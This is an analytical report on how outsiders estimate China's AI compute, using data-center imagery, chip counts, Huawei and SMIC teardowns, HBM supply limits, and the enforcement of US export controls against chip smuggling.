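The Federation of American Scientists study cautions that it may not be feasible to identify even very large data centers without knowing roughly where they are, because the buildings can look too generic. Satellite images also reveal more about construction than operation, since little changes on the outside once a site is finished.

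Heat and electricity readings could help show whether a data center is operating. The satellite company SatVu took a thermal image of a large Bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 meters. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the image showed where heat was leaking and how much. SatVu launched a second satellite with the same resolution in March 2026. However, heat alone would not distinguish Bitcoin mining from AI computing.

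*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes measuring electricity use by obtaining a country's grid data through espionage, or by using devices that measure activity on the grid. These readings would show how much power a site uses, whereas a count of its cooling units shows only the most it could use. But they can't show how much of that power goes to AI if the site also runs other heavy computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests that states agree to keep AI chips in separate buildings, though a rival that hasn't signed an agreement has no reason to do this.

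### What is harder in China

Epoch AI developed its method in the United States, where local governments often post building, water and air-quality permits online. An air permit may list every backup generator and its capacity, and the application may include blueprints. Analysts get much less information in China. Local authorities there do publish some milestones, but the notice about Horinger's Building 2 gave a stage of completion and no equipment list. Without permits, it is especially hard to predict how far a site will expand until the land has been cleared.

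Chinese builders also often put substations inside rectangular buildings, so that only the cables show. Analysts then lose one of the three features they use to recognize a data center, and they can't estimate the substation's power from the size of its equipment, the way they did for the third substation at Colossus. The builders probably aren't trying to hide anything. The Federation of American Scientists study lists noise, heat and compact gas-insulated equipment as reasons for building substations indoors, and found the same practice in the Emirates.

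Even a well-measured site may have an unknown user. In October 2026 Epoch AI changed its listed owner of the chips at a data center in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, from the operator VNET to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and marked the change "speculative". The users of American sites can be unknown too, because contracts to rent compute are often secret. Intelligence on a foreign laboratory's next model depends on knowing which chips that laboratory can use, and a map of buildings does not show this.

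Small sites are the largest gap in these estimates. Epoch AI warns that data centers under 100 MW are numerous and could hold a significant share of all compute. They may occupy ordinary commercial buildings and lack the features that analysts look for. Aircraft and drones would do better than satellites because they offer centimeter-scale resolution and side views, but *How to Catch a GPU* notes that they need the host's cooperation or have to fly covertly.

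China may have many such sites. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, counts more than 30 cities that are developing AI compute centers, often with subsidies. Many data centers in the west of the country still do general computing and storage, so analysts have to work out which buildings are used for AI. Weaker chips make Chinese AI sites easier to notice because they draw more power for the same computing capacity. At Horinger's ratio, a cluster of 10,000 H100e would draw about 21 MW, twice the usual figure.

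The database still covers only part of the world's AI compute. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that in November 2025 it covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered. By September 2026 it included 86 sites and covered an estimated 44%, and on 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are American, and the sum of the Chinese entries is not a reliable estimate of China's total.

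### Adding up the chips

The other approach is to count chips, which doesn't require finding any buildings. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, counts every chip that Chinese companies could have obtained and reaches a total of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents.

| Source of chips | Median estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
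| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2,800,000 | 1,800,000–4,800,000 |

The estimate of legal imports is the most reliable part, because the American sellers are public companies whose filings reveal much of their Chinese business. The estimate of domestic production is based on unit estimates for Huawei and nine smaller makers, and on published specifications that their chips may not meet in practice. It excludes the smallest firms because their chips' specifications are not public.

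The estimates for smuggled and rented chips come from simulations, which draw each uncertain input at random from a plausible range thousands of times and collect the results. These estimates change with each new report. News of a single alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro raised the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Rented capacity is the largest and least certain part of the total. The estimate starts from known projects, above all a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that links ByteDance with the American cloud company Oracle, and adds a multiplier for undiscovered ones. The four big American cloud providers declined to say how much of their compute serves Chinese companies. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories can use this pool for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Those delays would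 be a real obstacle to spreading one run over several countries, but would hardly matter for a run inside a single foreign cluster, which is closer to what Johor offers.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that governments can use customs records to track key components of large computing facilities across borders. These records work best for legal imports, which are already the best-known part of the count. Smugglers declare goods falsely or not at all, and chips rented abroad never enter China. Records from third countries may be more useful, since a surge of servers into a country with few AI companies would at least give analysts a place to look.

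ChinaTalk gets its range for the total by adding up the low ends and the high ends of the four parts. The true figure would lie at either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction at once, so if the errors are independent, the range is wider than the 90% confidence interval ChinaTalk says it is. The author nonetheless calls the result reliable only to within an order of magnitude. A colleague, Nick Corvino, made a separate estimate based on what China's models would need for training and serving users, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. This is encouraging, but two estimates with such wide margins could easily agree by luck.

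### Beijing's figures

Chinese officials measure computing capacity in EFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second, and usually at a different precision. Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number, and most chips do fewer operations per second at higher precision. The H100, for example, performs 16-bit operations half as fast as 8-bit operations.

According to data from the 2025 China Computing Power Conference, which Tao cites, China had 788 EFLOPS of AI compute at 16 bits in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. Mistaking this for an 8-bit figure would halve the estimate to 400,000. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives China's national target for 2025 as 300 EFLOPS, but in 32-bit operations, so the two numbers cannot be compared without knowing which chips the planners had in mind.

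A more recent official figure, from a government speech cited in a reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article, is 1,590 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2025. If that is also at 16 bits, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. The market research firm IDC had projected 1,037 EFLOPS for the same date. ChinaTalk's comparable figure, which covers only chips in China and so excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad, is equivalent to 1.8 million H100s.

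The figures of 1.6 and 1.8 million are surprisingly close, given how differently they were calculated. Officials presumably add up the chips that data centers report as installed. An owner of smuggled chips has good reason not to report them, while a local government that received subsidies for a compute center has reason to overstate its capacity. ChinaTalk counts chips sold, including any that have since failed or never left a warehouse. These errors may partly cancel out.

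China's share of world compute depends just as much on definitions. Tao quotes Epoch AI's estimate that China has about 15% and the United States about 70%, and a RAND estimate that the American lead in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e is 14% of a world total of 20 million, but the share falls to 9% without the rented chips. A tighter export rule would affect the chips inside China and a rule on cloud services would affect the rented ones, so officials considering either rule need a separate figure for each group.

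## Chip teardowns and estimates of Chinese chip production

Domestic production accounts for about a third of the Chinese compute that ChinaTalk counted. Export controls can restrict it only indirectly, through the machines and components that factories need. Outsiders study it through teardowns and estimates of how many chips the factories can make. Most of this work concerns Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, and SMIC, the country's leading foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs. Huawei calls its AI processors Ascend.

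### How a teardown works

Analysts begin by buying the product, which is easier for a phone than for a processor that goes straight to data centers. Governments can also obstruct their work. In October 2025 China put TechInsights, an Ottawa firm that specializes in teardowns, on its "unreliable entity" list, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process*. TechInsights still analyzed Huawei's next phone by December.

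Analysts open the chip's package, the housing that holds one or more dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits). Markings on the parts may give the maker, the model and the week of packaging. The analysts photograph each die under a microscope and label its blocks by comparing it with earlier chips. Then they cut thin slices through the die and use an electron microscope to image the transistors and the layers of wiring above them. They use these images to measure pitch, the distance from one repeated feature to the next. Names such as "7 nanometer" refer to a generation of manufacturing and not to a measured dimension, so analysts identify the process by comparing pitches with those of chips from known factories.

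In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) describe one teardown in unusual detail. Their laboratory at the research firm SemiAnalysis took apart the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro phones, which SMIC makes on a process called N+3. They compared it with a cheap phone chip that Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading foundry, makes on its N6 process. In both chips the transistor gates repeat every 57 nanometers. SMIC's finest wires repeat every 32.5 nanometers, compared with about 40 for TSMC's. They calculated a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6.

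A single measurement can mislead. SMIC's finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's latest processors, but Ahmad and Wagner call that comparison cherry-picked because these wires only make short connections within a group of transistors. Their own numbers come from a handful of cuts. One cut seemed to show an unusual new circuit layout until they identified the chemical elements in it and realized they had cut into the adjacent memory.

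A teardown can establish which factory made a particular chip and by what process, but other units of the same product may contain different parts. Among the Mate 80 Pro Max phones that SemiAnalysis bought, the laboratory found memory from both Samsung and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, so an analyst with only one phone could have reported either supplier. A teardown also cannot measure production volume or yield, because a working chip looks the same whether the factory discarded one die in ten or nine in ten. Extra manufacturing steps suggest a higher cost, but a teardown cannot determine the amount.

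### Huawei's phones and the limits of Chinese lithography

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro at the end of August 2023 without disclosing how powerful its processor was. Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023) reported that by 4 September TechInsights had concluded that SMIC made the processor on a 7-nanometer process, N+2. Features on the 107-square-millimeter die pointed to SMIC. TechInsights identified the process after measuring the gate, fin and wire pitches. The chip's dimensions were finer than those of SMIC's 14-nanometer process but coarser than those of 5-nanometer chips.

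The finding mattered because SMIC had made a 7-nanometer chip without the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and build up each fine pattern in several steps, a method called multi-patterning. The news was less surprising than it seemed, because SemiAnalysis had reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping an earlier 7-nanometer chip.

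Later teardowns have lowered expectations as often as they have raised them. Before Huawei released the Mate 70 in 2024, it was rumored to have a 6-nanometer chip. PhoneArena's *Mystery solved as report tells us which chip powers Huawei's Mate 70* reports that TechInsights found another 7-nanometer one. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025) identified the N+3 process in the Kirin 9030 and rated it well short of commercial 5-nanometer processes. SemiAnalysis, a competitor, reached a similar conclusion six months later, which makes both findings more credible.

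The newest case is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei introduced in a folding phone on 7 September 2026. On 30 September, the analysis firm Kurnal Insights published photographs showing two stacked dies of about 121 square millimeters each, one for computing and one for fast memory, according to *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports a separate teardown with a similar result. Huawei calls this stacking LogicFolding, and it fits more transistors into a given area without finer lithography. Based on the photographs, a commentator on X attributed the computing die to N+3 and the memory die to N+2, but this is weaker evidence than measured pitches. Epoch AI does not expect LogicFolding in an Ascend processor until 2030, partly because stacking becomes much harder with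 large, hot dies.

Teardowns provide useful but indirect evidence about lithography. Ahmad and Wagner found that the finest wires on SMIC's N+3 are consistent with quadruple patterning, while double patterning was enough for TSMC's N6. The extra steps make SMIC's density expensive to achieve and add chances of misalignment. They caution that their images can distinguish double from quadruple patterning but cannot reveal the wavelength of light used. If SMIC secretly obtained EUV machines, simpler patterning in a teardown might hint at it, but only after the chips were on sale.

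Epoch AI expects China to produce its own advanced lithography machines only after 2030. Until then, SMIC would be limited to roughly a 5-nanometer equivalent process, with half the density of TSMC's best. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to another foundry, Hua Hong, so analysts who watch only SMIC's factories will miss part of the output.

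### TSMC's dies in Huawei's AI processors

The phones show what SMIC can make, but the Ascend processors depend heavily on foreign parts. By 25 August 2025, TechInsights (2025) had obtained the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's best AI processor, and finished its initial analyses. It found dies from TSMC and components from the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix in multiple samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The memory included an older type of HBM.

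Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, recount that reverse engineers had already matched dies in Huawei's earlier Ascend 910B to dies that TSMC made for a Chinese firm, Sophgo. Huawei had obtained the dies through intermediaries despite the export controls. Blablová and Rahman put the number it obtained at over 2 million, and TrendForce, a market research firm, relays the same figure from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts it at nearly 3 million for 2023 and 2024.

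A 910B has one of these dies and a 910C has two. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from late 2024 through 2025 and will make another 430,000 910Cs in 2026. If a fifth of the packages fail during assembly, these processors need about 3 million dies in total. The dies in McGuire's count could have supplied nearly all of these processors, with few left over for 910Bs that Huawei made earlier. This supports McGuire's suspicion that TSMC made the vast majority of the dies, but it does not prove that SMIC made none, and TechInsights examined only a few samples. Huawei's output in those years is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do without help.

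### From wafers to finished chips

To estimate how many finished chips Huawei can produce, analysts calculate two limits and take the lower one:

- Logic limit = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per package × packaging yield
- Memory limit = HBM available ÷ HBM per chip × packaging yield

A wafer is the round disc of silicon on which a factory prints the dies, and packaging yield is the share of packages that survive assembly. The number of wafers SMIC reserves for Huawei is hard to find out, so the table below starts from an arbitrary 10,000. For yield it uses an illustration from Epoch AI, in which 70% of phone dies of 137 square millimeters work and defects fall evenly across the wafer. The chance that a die escapes every defect then shrinks exponentially with its area:

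- Yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area), where 70% at 137 mm² implies 0.0026 defects per mm²

| | Ascend 910C (two dies of 665 mm²) | Ascend 950 (two dies of 400 mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per 300 mm wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies from 10,000 wafers | 142,000 | 505,000 |
| Packages, at two dies each | 71,000 | 252,000 |
| Finished chips, at 80% packaging yield | 57,000 | 202,000 |

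With the smaller dies, the same wafers give more than three times as many chips. Each 950 has only about two-thirds of the 910C's peak computing power, but the wafers would still provide more than twice as much total compute. When Huawei announced that its 2026 chips would be weaker than the 910C, McGuire took it as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in volume. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield, and both explanations could be right.

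The defect rate affects the logic limit most, and outsiders know little about it. If 49% of phone dies worked instead of 70%, the yield of the 950's dies would fall to 12%, and the number of finished chips would fall from 202,000 to 71,000. Blablová and Rahman cite reported yields below 50% for SMIC's 7-nanometer process, compared with 90% for TSMC, but such figures mean little without the die size.

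TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) predicted low yields for large chips on N+3 and judged the process unviable for them. According to Epoch AI, Huawei was already mass-producing the Ascend 950 on N+3 that quarter. No public teardown appears to have confirmed who makes its dies. TechInsights may still be right about the yields, since a 400-square-millimeter die is about three times the size of a phone chip's. If so, the viability of the process depends on how much waste Huawei and the state are willing to pay for.

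### The memory limit

Epoch AI believes that memory sets the lower limit in 2026. Its estimate begins with the foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before the United States restricted sales in December 2024:

- Huawei's stockpile: 13 million stacks × 16 GB × 80% share = 166 million GB
- Used through 2025: (300,000 910Bs × 64 GB + 610,000 910Cs × 128 GB) ÷ 80% packaging yield = 122 million GB
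- Left for 2026: 45 million GB × 80% packaging yield ÷ 128 GB = 280,000 910Cs

The last figure is the difference between two large and uncertain numbers, so small errors in either change it a lot. The remainder would support only 150,000 chips if Huawei received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, and only 40,000 if the stockpile was 10 million stacks.

Epoch AI then adds 150,000 910Cs, because it thinks smuggled memory spared that much of the stockpile in 2025. The estimate for 2026 has four parts:

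| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that is probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

The total is most sensitive to assumptions about timing. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month in 2026. Epoch AI treats the second number as the rate at the end of 2026 and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Together these choices cut the 2026 output from Chinese HBM from close to a million to 240,000. Without them, the total would be above 2 million. Both choices are reasonable, since a factory that expands during the year does not produce at its December rate in January. But an error of a few months in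 dating CXMT's expansion would change the total more than most new evidence about SMIC would.

The estimate for smuggled memory is the most speculative. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result a scenario.

The 950PR accounts for half the total, and outsiders disagree about what memory it has. *Китай смеется над санкциями США* (2026), from the Russian technology outlet CNews, describes it as HBM of Huawei's own design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the ordinary low-power memory found in phones. A purported photograph shows the memory too far from the computing dies to be HBM, and the chip has low bandwidth, meaning it moves data in and out of memory slowly. Epoch AI is probably right, but the photograph is unconfirmed, and a teardown could settle the question.

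Evidence for later years is thinner. Huawei is to present an HBM design at a chip conference in 2027, according to the Russian article *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026). The design bonds a control chip to a stack of five wafers, which requires very precise alignment and could lower yield and raise cost. So far only the conference program describes the design, and it does not show how many stacks Huawei can make.

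*Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) relays claims that Huawei is building memory factories with the state-controlled company SwaySure, which Huawei denies. If the claims are true, an estimate based only on CXMT and XMC leaves out a supplier. Counting only those two, Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make about 1 million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of what Epoch expects from Nvidia.

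### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 to 800,000 chips.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 (all of China) | 200,000 | |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 | |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2,000,000 |
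| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Huawei's expectation, as the Wall Street Journal reported it | | 1,500,000 |

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing dies with chips. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 910Cs, but expected a shortage of HBM to limit output to 300,000 finished chips. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, reports that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. At two dies per package, that is enough for 800,000 chips, about half the 1.5 million units the Journal reported.

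Foreign parts explain more of the difference between estimates. TSMC's dies and Korean memory should count toward an estimate of how many chips Chinese companies will receive, but not toward an estimate of what Chinese factories can make on their own. The Commerce Department published its figure without a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes these parts.

The Institute for Progress estimate that Feith cited puts Chinese output at one or two percent of American output. This falls between Epoch AI's two estimates, which are slightly under 4% of Nvidia's compute with memory from all sources and around 1% with Chinese HBM alone. American output also includes other companies' AI chips, which would make the Institute's percentage lower than one based on Nvidia alone.

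Epoch AI points out that its total for 2026 is close to Huawei's own expectation. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because half of the total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report of Huawei's plans and would match Huawei's number even if both were wrong.

No audited count exists to check the 2025 forecasts against, but Epoch AI's later estimate suggests that most were too low. In December 2025, after Washington approved exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, McGuire argued for keeping the controls. He included 800,000 chips as a deliberately aggressive case, twice the highest public estimate. Within a year, Epoch AI's main estimate was the same figure. If that is right, Huawei alone made four times as many chips as the Commerce Department had expected from all of China. The low forecasts probably underestimated Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TrendForce had relayed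 a report that Huawei held enough HBM for more than a year of production, and the stockpile did last through 2025.

Forecasts of chip performance have more often overestimated Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman wrote in July 2025 that, if the trend held, Chinese chips could match Western ones in memory bandwidth within a generation, though they warned that controls on high-bandwidth memory might prevent this. TrendForce reports that Huawei's next chip, the 950PR, has a bandwidth of 1.4 terabytes per second, less than half the 910C's 3.2 and below the 1.6 that Huawei had promised. Huawei had also promised 2 quadrillion operations per second at 4-bit precision, but CNews reports 1.56 quadrillion for the released chip. If 8-bit performance fell short by the same proportion, Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100 equivalents for 2026 would be about 80,000 too high.

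These errors matter much less for the comparison with America than they do for a Chinese laboratory, or for an analyst estimating how large a model that laboratory could train next year. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates, it would produce only about 8% as much compute as Nvidia.

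## Intelligence work behind AI chip export controls

By ChinaTalk's count, about two-thirds of China's compute comes from foreign chips that Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. American export controls determine which of these channels are legal. To enforce the controls, officials have to learn what particular companies are buying, where the goods go and who uses them. Their findings are also some of the best evidence of how much compute Chinese laboratories have.

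### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls. It does not let Nvidia sell China its most advanced chips, such as the Blackwell generation, but Nvidia can lawfully sell weaker models such as the L20 and L2. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications to export the H200, an older but still powerful chip, case by case instead of presuming refusal. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, among other conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

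In November Nvidia stopped using this permission and did not explain why. In the previous quarter it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. An H200 is as fast as an H100 at 8-bit operations, so this stock exceeds the 460,000 H100e of legal imports that ChinaTalk counted.

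The controls on chipmaking tools depend more on the buyer. In a 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party explained that EUV machines may not go to China at all, while many other tools are off limits only to certain Chinese chipmakers. A December 2024 rule extended American controls to more goods made abroad with American technology and added controls on HBM, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. To apply the buyer-based controls, officials need to know which Chinese factories are advanced. The committee gave the example of a Shanghai factory that was reportedly preparing a 7-nanometer line but was not on the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions. Such a factory may already have its tools by the time governments agree that it is advanced.

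The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers remote access to chips. Exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese company could rent the same chips from a foreign owner. Suppliers now need a license if they know a data center will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The rule treats Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo the same way.

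Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 758 H100s, a small cluster by current standards.

BIS also added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

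### From a tip to a penalty

Most of the steps appear in the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing capacity in Southeast Asia, although nobody has been charged. The Departments of Justice and Commerce published a timeline on 17 November (Department of Justice, 2026).

Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity, which it did not describe. Barik's *Jensen Huang Row* recounts that Megaspeed was called 7Road International until 2023 and grew out of a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) reported that the company had empty premises. Neither fact proves smuggling, and a company that rents out remote computers needs little office space.

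In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Indirect sales matter because a front company often buys from a reseller. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the request may also reveal a reseller's transactions before the government has contacted the reseller.

The next step was an end-use check, a visit to confirm that goods are where the buyer promised and that the buyer is using them as agreed. In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean police went to Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Such visits require the host government's cooperation. In China they need advance permission, can take weeks or months to arrange and take place under escort by Chinese security personnel, according to a congressional letter that the House committee quotes. That delay can give a company time to prepare for the check.

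After the visit, the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. Even so, a Malaysian subsidiary received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says Commerce had given it permission. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

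Spy agencies had also collected material on the company. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* relays a CNN report that intercepted communications about Alice Huang, the executive the agents had interviewed, led the Secretary of State to circulate a classified memo. Officials disagreed over evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited her, which Beijing denies, and the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion.

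Intercepts like these are hard to use in court. Defendants are entitled to see much of the evidence against them, so an agency that lets prosecutors use an intercept risks revealing its methods. A judge can approve an unclassified substitute, but only if the defendant can still mount a proper defense. Investigators often treat the intelligence as a tip instead and gather the same facts from invoices, bank transfers, customs forms and witnesses. This takes time, and it may fail when that evidence is in China.

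DeepSeek is probably an example of that last problem. According to the House committee's account, a senior American official told Reuters in February 2026 that the company was using banned Blackwell chips, "likely clustered at its data center in Inner Mongolia". The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of which chips it had used. The claim is specific enough to suggest good intelligence, but the public cannot check it.

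Listing a company is easier than prosecuting it, because Commerce needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, and can rely on classified material. Senator Maria Cantwell complained in November that the department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated security warnings. Investigators sometimes want restrictions delayed to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known of their interest since the visit in June 2025.

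The Justice Department counts seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and says the Commerce Department's monetary penalties across all export control cases are eighteen times those under Biden. These figures show more effort but do not measure what share of the smuggling the government catches. The House committee calls enforcement under-resourced, and says that low legal caps on civil penalties give exporters little reason to check their customers carefully.

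Penalties can still be large. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for supplying a Chinese military university through front companies. Few cases have finished, though, and this one concerned software rather than chips.

### What the smuggling cases show

Most of the chip cases are recent and still open. The table draws on the House committee's report and two Department of Justice announcements, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The table's claims are allegations except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

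| Case | Value | Route and disguise | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers | Pass-through company, false documents, dummy servers | Two arrested, one a fugitive |
| Owner of a California technology company, October 2026 | Over $300 million of servers | False paperwork, shipments through third countries | Arrested on a three-count indictment |
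| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempts | Chips relabeled with a fictitious brand and declared as "adapters" | One guilty plea, two arrested and charged |
| Florida real estate front company, November 2025 | $3.89 million in transfers from China | Shipments through Malaysia and Thailand | Four arrested and charged |

Officials have revealed little about what first alerted them to smuggling, perhaps because smugglers would learn from it. One clue investigators can use is payment from someone other than the stated buyer. In a Los Angeles case, a front company sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia, but the money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, not the stated users.

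The Super Micro case is the most troubling for those who rely on inspections, because prosecutors say the defendants staged dummy servers so that inspectors would find the right number of machines in the right place. Counting the machines would not reveal this, but switching them on and checking their serial numbers probably would. Jay Clayton, now Director of National Intelligence, was the US attorney whose office brought the case.

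Even the size of the $2.5 billion case is uncertain. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", which would put the price at $2.5 million or more per server. In another case, smugglers allegedly tried to order 750 servers for $170 million, or about $227,000 each. The FBI official may have meant whole racks of equipment, or only the servers that agents had traced. At $227,000 per server, with the usual eight chips in each, $2.5 billion would buy about 88,000 chips.

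### Estimating the total

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used a simulation to estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk, which treats those chips as roughly equal to H100s, ran a similar simulation for 2025 and got a median of 312,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 176,000 to 565,000.

For 2025, ChinaTalk accounted for Blackwell chips' greater power, the ban on the H20, and a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion in Nvidia chips was smuggled in one quarter. The high end of its 2025 range is about three times the low end, compared with about 45 times for 2024. The range is narrower partly because ChinaTalk raised the low end after the Super Micro indictment, a single case that has yet to go to trial. It does not mean that outsiders knew much more about 2025.

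Seizures and indictments are a poor measure of total smuggling because they include only the smuggling that failed or was discovered. When the government hires more investigators, the number of cases can rise while smuggling falls. The House committee describes enforcement as largely reactive, often beginning only after the goods have been rerouted or relabeled, when there may be nothing left to seize. Single cases can also distort the totals. The Super Micro case accounts for more than four-fifths of the value in the table, and without it the recorded smuggling would be worth only a few hundred million dollars.

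A count of smuggled chips may also overstate the computing power they provide. Nvidia does not service smuggled clusters, and outsiders do not know how well Chinese engineers repair them.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip that could prove its own location would make diversion much easier to detect. One method uses response time. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

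- Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fiber. If a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, and more likely within 1,000. The nearest part of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the mainland.

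A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but would have to steal the key to make it seem closer. A slow or missing reply proves little, since congested networks also cause delays and an owner may keep the machines off the internet. Investigators could still use either one to decide which buyer to visit first.

The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require security mechanisms in exported AI chips, and would let the department choose the technology. In spring 2026, the House committee was still urging Congress to pass it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software of this kind, but customers could choose whether to install it, and a smuggler would choose not to.

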